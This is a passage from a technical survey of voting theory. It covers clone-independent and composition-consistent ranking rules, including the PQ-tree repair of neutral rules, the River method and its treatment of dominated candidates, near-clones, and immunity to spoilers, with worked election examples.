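The rule would have to return exactly the rankings in both rows, which is impossible because the rows differ. This conflict does not arise for rules that return only winners, since all three candidates win under both groupings.

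The conflict arises because equal numbers of voters rank the candidates in one order and in its reverse. With an odd number of voters, one order must be more common, and a rule can return only that order. Berker and colleagues suggest using this idea to build an anonymous, composition-consistent ranking rule for odd electorates, but leave the details to later work.

Schulze adds a refined tie-breaking procedure to his method, partly to make it composition-consistent. The procedure produces a complete ranking, which may depend on chance. He requires each order of the clones to be as likely in the full election as when the clones stand alone. In the 15-voter election, b must therefore finish above c, and b wins.

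This condition is weaker than the one that rules out anonymity. A rule that copies a randomly chosen ballot in the two-voter election ranks a above b half the time and b above c half the time, as it would if either pair stood alone. But a finishes above b only when both finish above c. With two separate stages, the order within the group would not depend on the group's position.

Schulze's condition allows this kind of dependence. If a clone set wins with probability 1/2, and one of its members would win among the clones alone with probability 1/2, that member's probability of winning the full election can be anything from 0 to 1/2. If the two stages were independent, it would be exactly 1/4.

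The refinement is also slower. Its number of steps can grow with the sixth power of the number of candidates, compared with the cube for the basic method.

### Repairing any neutral rule

Berker and colleagues found a way to make any neutral rule composition-consistent. Clone sets can overlap, as {a, b} and {b, c} do in the two-voter election, so if one simply built the two stages into the rule, the winner might depend on which set one merged first. Their method therefore organizes all the clone sets in a PQ-tree, a data structure that Booth and Lueker introduced in 1976 and that Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko applied to clones in 2012.

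The candidates are the leaves of the tree, and each branching point, or node, represents the group of all the candidates below it. Its children are the smaller groups or single candidates directly below. There are two types of node:

- At a P-node, no combination of two or more children forms a clone set, unless it includes all of them.
- At a Q-node, every ballot lists the children in one particular order or in its exact reverse. Any run of neighboring children is therefore a clone set.

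Suppose the ballots are a > b > c > d and d > c > a > b. The top of the tree is a Q-node with three children: the group {a, b}, c, and d. The first ballot lists them in that order and the second in reverse. The other clone sets, {c, d} and {a, b, c}, are runs of neighboring children.

The repaired rule starts at the top of the tree and works downward:

1. At a P-node, apply the original rule to the children as if each were a single candidate, and continue with every winner.
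2. At a Q-node, apply the original rule to the first two children only. If the first wins, continue with the first child. If the second wins, continue with the last child. If they tie, continue with all the children.
3. Elect every candidate reached at the bottom.

Comparing two children is enough at a Q-node because the same voters prefer the earlier child in every pair. If the second child beats the first, every later child beats every earlier one, so the last child beats all the others.

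In the 15-voter election, the top of the tree is a P-node with children a, {b, c} and d. Schulze's method elects the group {b, c} and then elects b within it. Similarly, repaired instant-runoff voting elects a₂ in the twelve-voter election.

The repair changes nothing if there are no clones or if the original rule is already composition-consistent. It preserves anonymity and the guarantee of a single winner. If the original rule always elects a Condorcet winner when there is one, so does the repaired rule, because at every node the child that contains the Condorcet winner beats all the others. If the original rule never elects anyone outside the Smith set, neither does the repaired one.

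The repair can be applied to original ranked pairs without choosing a tie-breaking voter. In the 1989 election, b and b′ are the only clones. The procedure starts with the six-candidate version, in which b, c, e and f tie, and then chooses b over b′. The winners are b, c, e and f whether or not b′ stands, so nominating b′ no longer helps a.

The repair can also reduce computation. Building the tree takes time proportional to at most nm³ for n voters and m candidates. The original rule then runs at most m times, each time on no more candidates than the largest number of children at any P-node, or two if there are no P-nodes. Finding all tied winners of original ranked pairs is NP-hard in general, but the repaired version can be fast even with many candidates if they form small nested groups.

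Other properties can be lost, including monotonicity. Berker and colleagues give an example based on plurality voting with 11 voters:

- Two rank a₁ > a₂ > a₃ > b, four rank a₃ > a₁ > a₂ > b, and two rank a₂ > a₃ > a₁ > b.
- Three rank b > a₁ > a₂ > a₃.

The three clones beat b by 8 to 3 as a group. Among the clones, a₁ has five first places, a₃ has four and a₂ has two, so repaired plurality elects a₁. Now one of the last three voters moves a₁ to the top, giving the ballot a₁ > b > a₂ > a₃. No clone sets remain, so the rule becomes ordinary plurality, and a₁ loses to a₃ by three first places to four, even though the only change was to rank a₁ higher.

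A new voter with the ballot a₁ > b > a₂ > a₃ would cause the same problem. Their vote would change the winner from a₁, their first choice, to a₃, their last. Ordinary plurality voting has neither of these defects.

A candidate with no chance of winning can also change the result. Suppose z is added to the 15-voter election and ranked last on every ballot except two, which become a > d > b > z > c. Every other candidate beats z, so z is outside the Smith set and does not affect the result of unrepaired Schulze voting. But z separates b from c on those two ballots, so they no longer count as clones under the repair, and they tie again.

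The repaired rule keeps weaker versions of these properties, which apply only when a change leaves the clone structure intact. Berker and colleagues argue that clone sets reflect where the candidates stand in some shared space, so realistic changes to the ballots would not affect the clone sets. This seems too optimistic for a large electorate, where one careless voter can separate two clones. Tideman's complaint about ragged edges therefore applies here too, and repaired minimax still fails the test of one changed ballot among 27 million.

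There were two earlier proposals of this kind. Laffond, Lainé and Laslier considered the smallest composition-consistent rule that includes all the original rule's winners, but adding winners creates more ties and can prevent a Condorcet winner from winning alone. Heitzig described a similar repeated merging of clones in an unpublished 2002 paper, but did not specify which sets to merge first. Berker and colleagues expect their own repair to be most useful where copies are easy to make, as with web pages.

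### Should a candidate with clones withdraw?

A candidate might withdraw for fear of splitting the vote. In the twelve-voter election under plurality voting, a₂ has good reason to withdraw, because its clone a₁ then wins.

Dutta, Jackson and Le Breton studied such decisions in 2001. They assumed that every candidate most wants to win but may rank the other candidates in any order. They proved that among rules that elect any candidate whom all voters rank first, only dictatorship by one voter guarantees that no candidate can gain by withdrawing when everyone else runs.

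Berker and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that candidates prefer winners who are close to them in the clone structure. The distance between two candidates is one less than the size of the smallest clone set that contains both, or one less than the total number of candidates if there is no such set. In the twelve-voter election, a₂ is at distance 1 from a₁ and distance 3 from b. They also assume that the rule always elects exactly one candidate and that having no winner is the worst outcome for everyone.

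Under these assumptions, if the rule is independent of clones, running is a dominant strategy, meaning that a candidate never does worse by running, whatever the others do. Suppose x's entry changes the winner from y to z. If z is x, then x has its favorite result. Otherwise, if some clone set contains both x and y, a member of the smallest such set must still win, because y won before x entered. So z belongs to that set and is at least as close to x as y was. If no clone set contains both x and y, then y was already as far from x as possible, so z cannot be farther away.

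The assumption about preferences is strong. Berker and colleagues point out that two extremists from opposite sides would be clones if every voter ranked them both last, yet each might prefer almost anyone else to the other. Running can also cost money, and two candidates from one party may have to share a campaign budget.

Even when running is dominant, a candidate may find this hard to see. Under instant-runoff voting in the twelve-voter election, c might win if a₁ runs, because c wins when b withdraws and the others run. If a₁ withdraws, a₂ might win, because a₂ wins when all the others run. A nervous candidate might compare these outcomes, even though they depend on different choices by the other candidates and so don't make withdrawal better.

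Li (2017) calls an action obviously dominant if its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the best possible outcome of any alternative. Berker and colleagues make running obviously dominant by waiting to ask candidates whether they want to run until the count reaches the node directly above them in the PQ-tree. If that is a P-node, a₁ decides after learning that the group {a₁, a₂} has won. The worst outcome of running is then that a₂ wins, which is also the best outcome of withdrawing. At a Q-node, candidates decide one at a time, and the first to agree to run wins immediately.

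If a rule is already composition-consistent, this way of counting gives the same result as the rule itself, provided that someone from every clone set is willing to run. A party whose candidates are clones could therefore appear on the ballot under its own name and choose its candidate after winning. Under instant-runoff voting, by contrast, a₁ wins if both candidates are on the main ballot, but a₂ wins a later contest between them. Even under a composition-consistent rule, the results are guaranteed to match only if all the voters take part in the later contest. A primary open only to party members could choose a different candidate.

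## The River method and copies that every voter ranks lower (2004 to 2025)

Clone independence protects an election only against copies so close that no voter ranks anyone between the copy and the original. A less exact copy can still change who wins, even if every voter ranks it below the original. A candidate y Pareto-dominates x if every voter ranks y above x. Ranked pairs, Schulze's method, Split Cycle and Stable Voting never elect a dominated candidate, but Döring and colleagues showed that the presence of one can change the winner under all four methods.

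A rule is independent of Pareto-dominated alternatives if removing a dominated candidate never changes the winners. Fishburn studied this property in 1973 as the "reduction condition". It matters most where anyone can add a candidate, because it is easy to create a worse version of an existing one.

### A losing copy that changes the winner

The counterexample for ranked pairs has 22 voters and four candidates. These ballots produce its margins:

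- Six voters rank c > d > b > a, six rank d > b > a > c, and six rank b > a > c > d.
- Two rank b > d > a > c, one ranks b > c > a > d, and one ranks b > a > d > c.

Every voter ranks b above a, so b → a has a margin of 22. The other arrows are b → c (10), a → c (8), d → a (6), c → d (4) and d → b (2). Ranked pairs locks the four largest. It skips c → d, which would complete a cycle with d → a → c, then locks d → b because no locked path leads to d, so d wins. If a withdraws, ranked pairs locks b → c and c → d and skips d → b, so b wins.

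(The published proof lists d → a twice and has ranked pairs skip d → b, which would leave two candidates without an incoming arrow. The appendix of the April 2025 version also has a misprint. Its profile makes c and d tie, but reading its two b > a > d > c ballots as b > a > c > d restores the margin of 4.)

Candidate a is a worse version of b. It loses to d by 6 votes, while b loses to d by 2, but it still beats c by 8. This gives d a path to c through a that is stronger than c's victory over d, so supporters of d have a reason to nominate a. Only three voters rank anyone between b and a. If those voters moved a up to just below b, a and b would be clones and b would win.

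Split Cycle fails in the same election, because b and d tie when a runs and b wins alone when a withdraws. Schulze's method elects b in both cases, but it can fail with five candidates. In one example, all 78 voters rank b above a, and the other margins are: c → a (20), c → b (18), b → e (16), d → a (14), a → e (12), e → c (10), c → d (8), d → e (6) and b → d (4). Without a, the strongest path from c to d has strength 8 and the strongest from d to c has strength 6, so c wins. With a on the ballot, the path d → a → e → c has strength 10, and d wins.

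### One arrow into each candidate

Heitzig proposed River on the Election-Methods mailing list in April 2004. Electowiki's *River* links to three successive versions of the definition, the last of which closely resembles ranked pairs. River considers the arrows in the same order and locks each one unless:

- it would close a cycle with locked arrows, or
- the candidate it points to already has an incoming locked arrow.

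The candidate without an incoming arrow wins. In the 22-voter election, the second condition changes the result:

| Arrow | Margin | Ranked pairs | River |
|---|---|---|---|
| b → a | 22 | lock | lock |
| b → c | 10 | lock | lock |
| a → c | 8 | lock | refuse (c has an arrow) |
| d → a | 6 | lock | refuse (a has an arrow) |
| c → d | 4 | refuse (cycle) | lock |
| d → b | 2 | lock | refuse (cycle) |

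River elects b. If a withdraws, it locks b → c and c → d as before, and b still wins.

River always leaves exactly one candidate without an incoming arrow. If there were two, River must have considered an arrow from one to the other. The second condition could not have ruled out that arrow, and neither could the first, because no path can lead to a candidate who has no incoming arrow. The locked arrows therefore form a tree with the winner at the top. With 14 candidates, the tree has 13 arrows, while ranked pairs can lock as many as 91. (The name comes from reading the arrows backward, since streams merge on the way to the sea but rarely split.)

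If a candidate y beats River's winner, River must have left out the arrow from y to the winner because earlier arrows already formed a path from the winner to y. None of those arrows has a smaller margin than y's win, so the winner is immune and is always one of Split Cycle's winners.

*The River Voting Method* (Döring, Brill and Heitzig, 2026) reports preliminary simulations in which River agreed with ranked pairs and with Schulze's method more often than those two agreed with each other. River is monotonic and elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. But Electowiki cites an early criticism that adding voters who rank the winner first can make that candidate lose, a defect that ranked pairs and Schulze's method share.

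### Why dominated candidates make no difference

Suppose that all margins are different and nonzero, and that y dominates x. The arrow y → x has the largest possible margin, so River considers it first and locks it. The rest of the proof shows that River never locks an arrow from x.

Take any arrow x → z. Every voter who ranks x above z also ranks y above z, so y beats z by at least as much as x does. Since no two margins are equal, River considers y → z before x → z. There are three possibilities:

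- If River locks y → z, then z has an incoming arrow, so River refuses x → z.
- If River refuses y → z because z already has an incoming arrow, it refuses x → z for the same reason.
- If River refuses y → z because a locked path leads from z to y, that path continues to x through y → x. The arrow x → z would close a cycle, so River refuses it.

Candidate x therefore has one incoming arrow and no outgoing ones. It cannot be part of a cycle or use up the one incoming arrow that River allows another candidate, so removing it does not change River's other decisions. In ranked pairs, removing x can change other decisions because the method can lock both y → z and x → z, as it does with b → c and a → c in the 22-voter election.

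The proof still works if some voters prefer x to y, provided that y beats x, does at least as well as x against every other candidate, and beats x by a margin at least as large as any other margin involving x. Döring and colleagues call this quasi-Pareto dominance. If one of the 22 voters moved a above b, b would no longer Pareto-dominate a, but River would still ignore a. The weaker condition makes the result much more useful in a large election, where one careless voter can break unanimity.

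### Which tie orders preserve this

Equal margins are hard to avoid when one candidate dominates another. Unanimous contests all have the same margin, so if all margins differ, at most one contest is unanimous and the theorem covers at most one dominated candidate. A dominated clone also has the same margins as the original against every other candidate.

Döring and colleagues therefore require a tie order that puts y → z before x → z whenever y dominates x, and that keeps the remaining arrows in the same order when a candidate withdraws. With such an order, removing a dominated candidate never changes River's winner. One voter's ballot can supply the order if arrows with equal margins are sorted in ballot order, first by winner and then by loser. Every ballot ranks y above x, so y's arrows come before x's.

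Other tie orders can fail, even in the three-voter election that was a problem for Stable Voting. In that election, a dominates its clone a′, and every arrow except a → a′ has a margin of 1. Suppose the tie order is a′ → b, b → c, c → a, a → b, c → a′. River locks a → a′, a′ → b and b → c, then skips the rest, so a wins. If a′ withdraws, River locks b → c and c → a and skips a → b, so b wins. The clone helps a because a′ → b comes early in the tie order, while a → b comes late.

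Sorting the arrows by the first voter's ballot, a > a′ > b > c, puts a → b before the other arrows with a margin of 1, and a wins with or without a′. In this election, sorting by winners always elects the tie-breaking voter's first choice, while the 1989 order never does.

### Is River independent of clones?

In the abstract of their April 2025 paper, Döring and colleagues state that River is independent of clones, but the paper contains no theorem about clones. The 2026 conference version does. It proves clone independence for tie orders that meet three conditions, apart from not reordering the remaining arrows when a candidate withdraws:

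- All arrows from the same candidate are consecutive.
- All arrows from one candidate to the members of a clone set are consecutive.
- All arrows from members of a clone set are consecutive.

Sorting the arrows by winner and then by loser, in the order of a voter's ballot, meets these conditions because clones are next to each other on every ballot. The same ballot can therefore protect River against both clones and dominated candidates.

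The conference paper only sketches the proof, but the details are short. At every stage, the locked arrows form separate trees, some of which may contain only one candidate. River locks x → y exactly when y is at the top of its tree and x is in a different tree. Now compare the full election with one in which a stand-in s replaces the clones. Between groups of consecutive arrows, there are two possible situations. Either every tree that contains a clone has a clone at the top, or a single tree contains all the clones and has an outsider at the top. In the first situation, count all the trees with clones as one tree with s at the top. The two elections then stay in step:

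- An arrow between outsiders has the same effect in both elections.
- If outsider o is below a clone, the arrows from o to the clones can only join trees that have clones at the top. This changes nothing in the smaller election, where River refuses o → s.
- If o is in a tree without clones, its arrows put every clone below an outsider, just as o → s puts s below one.
- If the clones are already below an outsider, River refuses every arrow to them.
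- The first arrow from a clone to o has the same effect as s → o. Later ones have no further effect.
- Arrows between clones can only join trees that have clones at the top.

At the end, either the same outsider tops both trees, or a clone tops one and s tops the other. This also holds after a clone withdraws, so both of Tideman's conditions are met. The tie order does not matter if the only equal margins are those that clones make unavoidable. The order that failed in the three-voter election put b → c and c → a between the two clones' victories over b.

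But River can elect a clone that a majority ranks below another clone. In the 15-voter election from the previous section, clones b and c both beat a by 7, a beats d by 5, d beats both clones by 3, and b beats c by 1. If the tie-breaking ballot ranks c above b, River locks c → a first and refuses b → a. It then locks a → d, refuses d → c and locks d → b, so c wins even though a majority prefers b to c. Ranked pairs elects b in this election however ties are broken. Döring and colleagues confirm that River is not composition-consistent even with a tie order that protects it against clones, and leave open whether it would be with some other tie order.

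A group deciding between the two methods must therefore weigh electing the right clone against ignoring candidates whom everyone ranks below another.

### Every tie order at once

As with original ranked pairs, one can accept every candidate who wins under at least one tie order. Deciding whether a candidate can win in this way is NP-complete for ranked pairs, but *Cost-Free Neutrality for the River Method* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for River. It considers the arrows from largest margin to smallest and discards those that it can show River would refuse under every tie order. It gives each remaining arrow one of four labels:

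- A fixed arrow is locked under every tie order.
- A branching choice competes with another arrow of the same margin for the same candidate.
- A cycle choice may drop out because of a cycle.
- A cycle-branching choice can take the place of a stronger cycle choice into the same candidate.

The algorithm updates the labels as it finds new cycles. If a candidate has an incoming arrow of any type other than a cycle choice, River always locks some arrow into that candidate, so the candidate loses under every tie order. Every other candidate wins under at least one tie order.

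In the three-voter election, a → a′ is fixed, so a′ cannot win, and the algorithm discards c → a′. The four remaining arrows each have a margin of 1, which is the smallest margin in their cycles, so they are all cycle choices. The algorithm therefore returns a, b and c.

If a candidate w wins under some tie order, the algorithm can also find such an order. It builds a tree from w by repeatedly adding the strongest arrow from a candidate in the tree to one outside it. The tie order puts this tree's arrows before others with the same margin, and River then produces exactly this tree.

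Such a tree needs only one path from the winner to each other candidate. Ranked pairs must produce a ranking that also accounts for the contests between losing candidates, so its choices can interfere with one another in more ways. Brill and Fischer's hardness proof relies on this. In their election, d can win only through paths that start with an arrow to some T′ or F′. Those candidates already have incoming arrows with a margin of 4, so River leaves out every such arrow from d. Candidate d then always loses, whether or not the logic puzzle has a solution. This shows only that their proof does not carry over to River, but the new algorithm shows that the problem is not NP-hard for River unless P equals NP.

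The paper does not give an exponent for the running time, but its description implies an upper bound of roughly n⁶ for n candidates. *Conquering the Multiverse* (Malanowski 2024) gave an earlier algorithm with a bound of n⁵. It also showed that River with a single tie order takes time proportional to at most n² log n, since it only has to track which tree each candidate is in and which candidate is at the top of each tree.

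Removing a dominated candidate does not change the set of candidates who can win under at least one tie order. If y dominates x and River has locked y → x, then x → z can only have the effect that y → z would have had at the same point. Any candidate who wins with x on the ballot can therefore also win without x under some tie order. The converse holds because one can always put y's arrows before x's.

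It is still unknown whether this version of River is independent of clones, and Zavist and Tideman's counterexample does not settle the question. In that election, River's winners are a, b, b′, c, e and f when b′ stands, and a, b, c, e and f when b′ withdraws. Without b′, ranked pairs always locks c → d, which prevents a from winning. River can skip c → d if it has already locked a → d. It can then lock d → e, e → b, b → f and b → c, so a reaches both candidates who beat it, f and c, through the same clone, b.

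### Experiments

Döring, Malanowski and Neubert tested the algorithm on synthetic elections without a Condorcet winner, with 5 to 50 candidates and 10 to 200 voters. They compared it with two programs that try every tie order, one for River and one for ranked pairs. With seven or more candidates, both programs repeatedly exceeded a 30-minute limit, while the new algorithm took less than 0.1 seconds on the same elections.

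River was slightly slower than Schulze's method, Split Cycle and Stable Voting for up to 14 candidates. It became faster than Stable Voting at 15 candidates, and from 20 it was about as fast as Schulze's method and Split Cycle, or faster. It took longer when there were few voters relative to the number of candidates, probably because near-ties leave more arrows to keep track of.

Trying every tie order is a weak baseline for ranked pairs, because the search by Wang and colleagues can solve most ten-candidate elections in seconds. Döring, Malanowski and Neubert leave a comparison with that search to future work. The experiments show that River's tied winners are practical to compute, but they don't measure how much time River would save over the best available ranked pairs program.

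## Candidates who are almost clones (2026)

In the 22-voter election where a dominated candidate changes the ranked pairs winner, independence of clones does not protect b when a enters, because three voters rank someone between them. In large elections, at least a few voters usually rank someone between two similar candidates. Delemazure found no exact clones in 1,070 Scottish council elections, although parties often ran several candidates in the same ward. He asked whether clone-independent rules also protect pairs of candidates that only a few voters separate.

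### Two measures of closeness

Delemazure measures how close two candidates x and y are to being clones in two ways:

- They are α-deletion clones if the share of voters who rank someone between them is at most α. Deleting those voters would make x and y exact clones.
- They are β-swap clones if the average number of candidates between them, taken over all voters, is at most β. Each swap of two neighbors on a ballot can remove one candidate from the gap.

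Exact clones have a value of zero on both measures. The pairs in the 22-voter election have these values:

| Pair | Voters who separate them | Smallest α | Candidates in between, over all ballots | Smallest β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 3 | 0.14 | 3 | 0.14 |
| a, c | 7 | 0.32 | 13 | 0.59 |
| b, d | 8 | 0.36 | 15 | 0.68 |
| c, d | 9 | 0.41 | 15 | 0.68 |
| a, d | 18 | 0.82 | 18 | 0.82 |
| b, c | 21 | 0.95 | 24 | 1.09 |

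The average α is 1/2 and the average β is 2/3, as in every election with four candidates. A ballot with m candidates has m − 1 neighboring pairs out of m(m − 1)/2, so the average α is always (m − 2)/m. The average β is always (m − 2)/3. With four candidates, there is therefore always a pair that at least half the voters rank next to each other, so an α of 0.4 is not evidence that two candidates are similar.

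The measures can disagree when there are many candidates. In one of Delemazure's examples, nine of ten voters rank two candidates next to each other, but the tenth puts the other 98 candidates between them. The pair has an α of only 0.1 but a β of 9.8.

*Identifying Imperfect Clones in Elections* (Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter measure, the largest number of outsiders that any single voter puts inside the group. It also studies groups that only some of the voters rank together, as does *Discovering Consistent Subelections* (Janeczko, Lang and colleagues, 2024). Checking every pair of candidates is computationally easy under any of these measures, but larger groups are harder to find. It is NP-complete to decide whether there is a group of a given size with at most a given number of outsiders inside it, or to divide all the candidates into a given number of imperfect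 clone groups of up to three. A rule that merged near-clones before counting would therefore be slower than the methods that merge exact clones.

### The full and the weak condition

Full independence of approximate clones requires Tideman's two conditions to hold for every pair of α-deletion clones, or β-swap clones, no matter which candidate in the pair withdraws. The weak form requires them to hold for at least one choice of which candidate withdraws.

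Ranked pairs elects d in the 22-voter election. If a withdraws, b wins, which violates the full form. If b withdraws instead, ranked pairs locks a → c (8) and d → a (6) and skips c → d (4), so d still wins and the weak form holds.

No rule that follows the majority between two candidates can satisfy the full form for any α above zero. Suppose k voters rank a > b > c, k rank c > b > a, and one ranks a > c > b. Then b and c are exact clones, and only one voter in 2k + 1 separates a from b. Whoever wins, some withdrawal causes a violation:

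- If a wins and withdraws, b should win, but c beats b by one vote.
- If b wins and withdraws, c should win, but a beats c by one vote.
- If c wins and withdraws, b should win, but a beats b by one vote.

This failure is not very worrying. Candidate a beats both of the others, and the voter who separates a from b ranks a first and b last. There is no strong reason for b to inherit a's victory in such a close election. The weak form does not require this, since b can withdraw without changing the result.

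### How ranked pairs fails with four candidates

Delemazure proved that with four or more candidates, ranked pairs, Schulze's method and instant-runoff voting all fail even the weak form for every α above zero and every β above zero. The counterexample for ranked pairs works for many sizes of electorate. With 1,000 voters, the ballots are:

- 494 d > a > b > c, 487 c > a > b > d, and 10 b > c > a > d.
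- 4 d > c > a > b, 3 c > a > d > b, and 2 a > b > d > c.

Only 13 voters, or 1.3%, separate a from b. Ranked pairs elects a, but the withdrawal of either near-clone hands the election to an outsider:

| Arrow | Margin | All four stand | b withdraws | a withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a → b | 980 | lock | – | – |
| b → c | 12 | lock | – | lock |
| c → a | 8 | refuse | lock | – |
| a → d | 4 | lock | lock | – |
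| d → b | 2 | lock | – | lock |
| **Winner** | | a | c | d |

Candidates c and d tie head-to-head, but in each case the locked paths already determine their order.

Exact clones would have the same margin against c. Here a loses to c by 8 and b beats c by 12, because ten voters rank b > c > a and each adds 2 to the difference between the two margins. Three voters rank a > d > b, so a beats d by 4 while b loses to d by 2. Candidate a needs the path through b to overcome its loss to c, and b cannot replace a because b loses to d.

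Adding equal numbers of d > a > b > c and c > a > b > d ballots increases a's margin over b and changes no other margin. Adding enough of them can therefore make the share of separating voters arbitrarily small. Each of the 13 voters puts only one candidate between a and b, so the example also works under the stricter measure used by Faliszewski and colleagues.

Schulze's method and Split Cycle elect the same three winners, and Split Cycle does so without ties. River and Stable Voting always choose one of Split Cycle's winners, so they elect the same candidates and fail too.

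For instant-runoff voting, one version of the counterexample has 405 voters:

- 100 each rank a > b > c > d, b > a > c > d, and d > a > b > c.
- 101 rank c > d > a > b, two rank a > d > b > c, and two rank b > d > a > c.

The count eliminates d first, with 100 votes, and a eventually wins. If either a or b withdraws, two of its supporters move to d. The count then eliminates c first, with 101 votes, and d beats the remaining near-clone by 203 to 202. Only four voters rank another candidate between a and b.

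Delemazure leaves open whether any sensible rule satisfies the weak form for some α above zero when there are four or more candidates.

### Why three candidates are easier

With three candidates, ranked pairs and Schulze's method satisfy the weak form for every α if the election has a single winner. If there is a Condorcet winner, at least one of the near-clones loses and can withdraw without effect. Otherwise, suppose a and b are the near-clones, and a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. If c wins, b can withdraw, because c beats a. If a or b wins, a can withdraw, because b beats c.

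This argument works because there is only one outsider. In a cycle, one near-clone beats that outsider and the other loses to it, so one of the two withdrawals must give the right result, however similar or different a and b are. With two outsiders, each near-clone can lose to a different one, as a does to c and b does to d in the 1,000-voter election.

Delemazure extends the result to elections with more candidates, as long as the number of voters is odd, the Smith set has at most three members, and the rule chooses from the Smith set and ignores everyone outside it. The theorem also needs to require a single winner, which its statement omits. Without that requirement, it fails for a three-voter cycle with equal margins, where all three candidates tie and any withdrawal leaves only one winner.

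Instant-runoff voting satisfies the weak form with three candidates only up to an α of one third, again when there is a single winner. If a near-clone would be eliminated first, it can withdraw without changing the winner. If the outsider c would be eliminated first, then fewer than a third of the voters rank c first, and at most a third rank c between the near-clones a and b. At least half of this middle group prefer the same near-clone, say a. Together with the voters who rank c last, they form a majority that prefers a to c, so a wins if b withdraws.

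Above one third, the middle group can be large enough for c to draw level with whichever near-clone remains, which breaks the condition.

### How common near-clones and failures are

Delemazure looked for near-clones in three collections of rankings. One collection came from Scottish elections with 3 to 14 candidates. The analysis kept only voters who ranked every candidate, which left between 43 and 2,905 voters per election. In the average election, 24% of these voters separated the closest pair by ranking another candidate between them, compared with 45% for the closest pair from different parties. Of the 664 pairs separated by at most a fifth of the voters, 99.4% came from the same party. Voters who rank every candidate may not be typical, however.

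Exact clones are common when there are few voters. They appeared in 22 of 48 figure skating competitions, which had seven to nine judges, and in 943 of 2,581 votes (36.5%) from experiments on group deliberation, in which five people ranked four statements written by a language model. When five voters rank four candidates at random, exact clones appear 17.3% of the time.

The next table covers pairs that at least one voter but no more than a fifth of the voters separated. In the deliberation votes, that means exactly one voter of the five. It shows how often each rule broke the full and the weak form:

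| Rule | Scottish elections, full | Scottish elections, weak | Deliberation, full | Deliberation, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked pairs | 6% | 0% | 17% | 4% |
| Instant-runoff voting | 6% | 0% | 15% | 4% |
| Borda | 16% | 8% | 29% | 7% |
| Plurality | 16% | 13% | 27% | 8% |

(The published caption describes the original figures as rates of violation. They must be rates of success, since ranked pairs and instant-runoff voting score 100% for exact clones.)

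In the skating data, none of the four rules failed for such pairs. Delemazure left out Schulze's method, expecting it to behave much like ranked pairs.

The similarity of two candidates affects how often ranked pairs violates the full form. Across all pairs of candidates, however dissimilar, it did so for 22% of Scottish pairs and 38% of deliberation pairs. Many of these violations occur because the winner withdraws and the other candidate in the pair does not win instead. In 98% of the Scottish elections, no loser's withdrawal would have changed the result under ranked pairs, compared with 93% under instant-runoff voting and 68% under plurality.

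The weak form is less informative. In the deliberation votes, instant-runoff voting violated it for 5% of pairs that two of the five voters separated, but for only 3% of pairs that all five separated. When two candidates are far apart, one of them is often an obvious loser who can withdraw without changing the winner. Delemazure concludes that the weak form may be too weak to mean much in practice.

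Ranked pairs succeeded on all 1,240 pairs of exact clones in the deliberation votes, even though some margins are always equal with five voters and four candidates. These votes are not a very demanding test of the 1989 exception, however, because the 1989 counterexample has seven candidates.

Failures with near-clones require close contests as well as a few voters who separate the clones. Suppose s voters separate a from b. Moving b next to a on those ballots makes the two exact clones and changes each of b's margins by at most 2s. If every margin is then larger than 2s, and any two margins differ by more than 4s unless they must be equal because a and b are clones, the move reversed no contest. It can have reordered only a's and b's contests with the same outsider, and Tideman's proof shows that this is harmless. Ranked pairs therefore treats a and b as it would treat exact clones. In the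 1,000-voter counterexample, s is 13 and every contest involving an outsider has a margin of at most 12 votes.

### Spoilers who need not resemble anyone

Holliday and Pacuit drop the similarity requirement. Their condition, immunity to spoilers, requires a to win when b stands if a would win without b, a beats b head-to-head, and b does not win. Without the head-to-head requirement, the condition would be impossible to satisfy. In the nine-voter cycle from the first section, a would defeat c if b withdrew, but b beats a, so b is not a spoiler.

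The paper's simplified version of the 2009 Burlington election has 37 voters who rank Republican > Democrat > Progressive, 29 who rank Democrat > Progressive > Republican, and 34 who rank Progressive > Democrat > Republican. Instant-runoff voting eliminates the Democrat and elects the Progressive, even though the Democrat beats the Republican head-to-head by 63 to 37. The Republican is a spoiler because, without the Republican, the Democrat would beat the Progressive by 66 to 34.

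Only 29% of the voters separate these two candidates. The weak form of approximate clone independence holds because the Progressive would still win if the Democrat withdrew. This form rules out cases where each candidate's withdrawal would change the result, but it allows a spoiler who harms only one candidate.

Split Cycle, minimax, Copeland's rule, the Smith set, the Schwartz set and the uncovered set are immune to spoilers. Minimax is immune because a newcomer *b* who loses to *a* cannot increase *a*'s largest defeat or reduce anyone else's, so only *b* could overtake *a*.

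However, minimax is not independent of clones. In the first 27-voter election, adding clone w changes the minimax winner from x to the outsider z. This does not violate immunity to spoilers, because w beats x.

Ranked pairs and Schulze's method fail. Ranked pairs fails in the 22-voter election, where a's entry makes b lose even though every voter prefers b to a. Holliday and Pacuit's own example has five candidates. Its arrows, from largest margin to smallest, are c → e, e → b, a → b, b → c, c → d, d → a, e → d, a → e, d → b and c → a.

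Without e, ranked pairs locks a → b, b → c and c → d and skips the rest, so a wins. With e, it first locks c → e and e → b, so it must skip b → c. It can then lock d → a, and the final ranking is c > e > d > a > b. Adding e makes a lose, even though a beats e and e does not win. River also elects a without e and c with e, so it is not immune to spoilers either.

Whether ranked pairs satisfies near immunity also depends on the number of candidates. *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2023) defines near immunity, which applies only if a would be the sole winner without b. With three candidates, a must then beat both others, so every rule that elects Condorcet winners satisfies near immunity. With four, ranked pairs can violate it, as in the 22-voter election.

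Spoilers seem to be rare in real ranked elections, even under rules that allow them. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) cites a study that found the spoiler effect in two of 170 American elections. *The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections* (2024) reports that, under the multi-seat version of instant-runoff voting used in Scotland, 49 of 3,473 elected candidates (1.4%) would have lost their seats if a spoiler had been removed.

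Rules that always elect a Condorcet winner can have a spoiler only when there is no Condorcet winner. Holliday and Pacuit also found that Schulze's method and Split Cycle chose the same winners in all 315 real elections they tested, so Schulze's method had no spoilers in any of them. Anyone who wins under Schulze's method without a candidate b is also a Split Cycle winner without b. If they beat b head-to-head, they remain a Split Cycle winner when b stands, and they also win under Schulze's method because the two methods chose the same winners in these elections.

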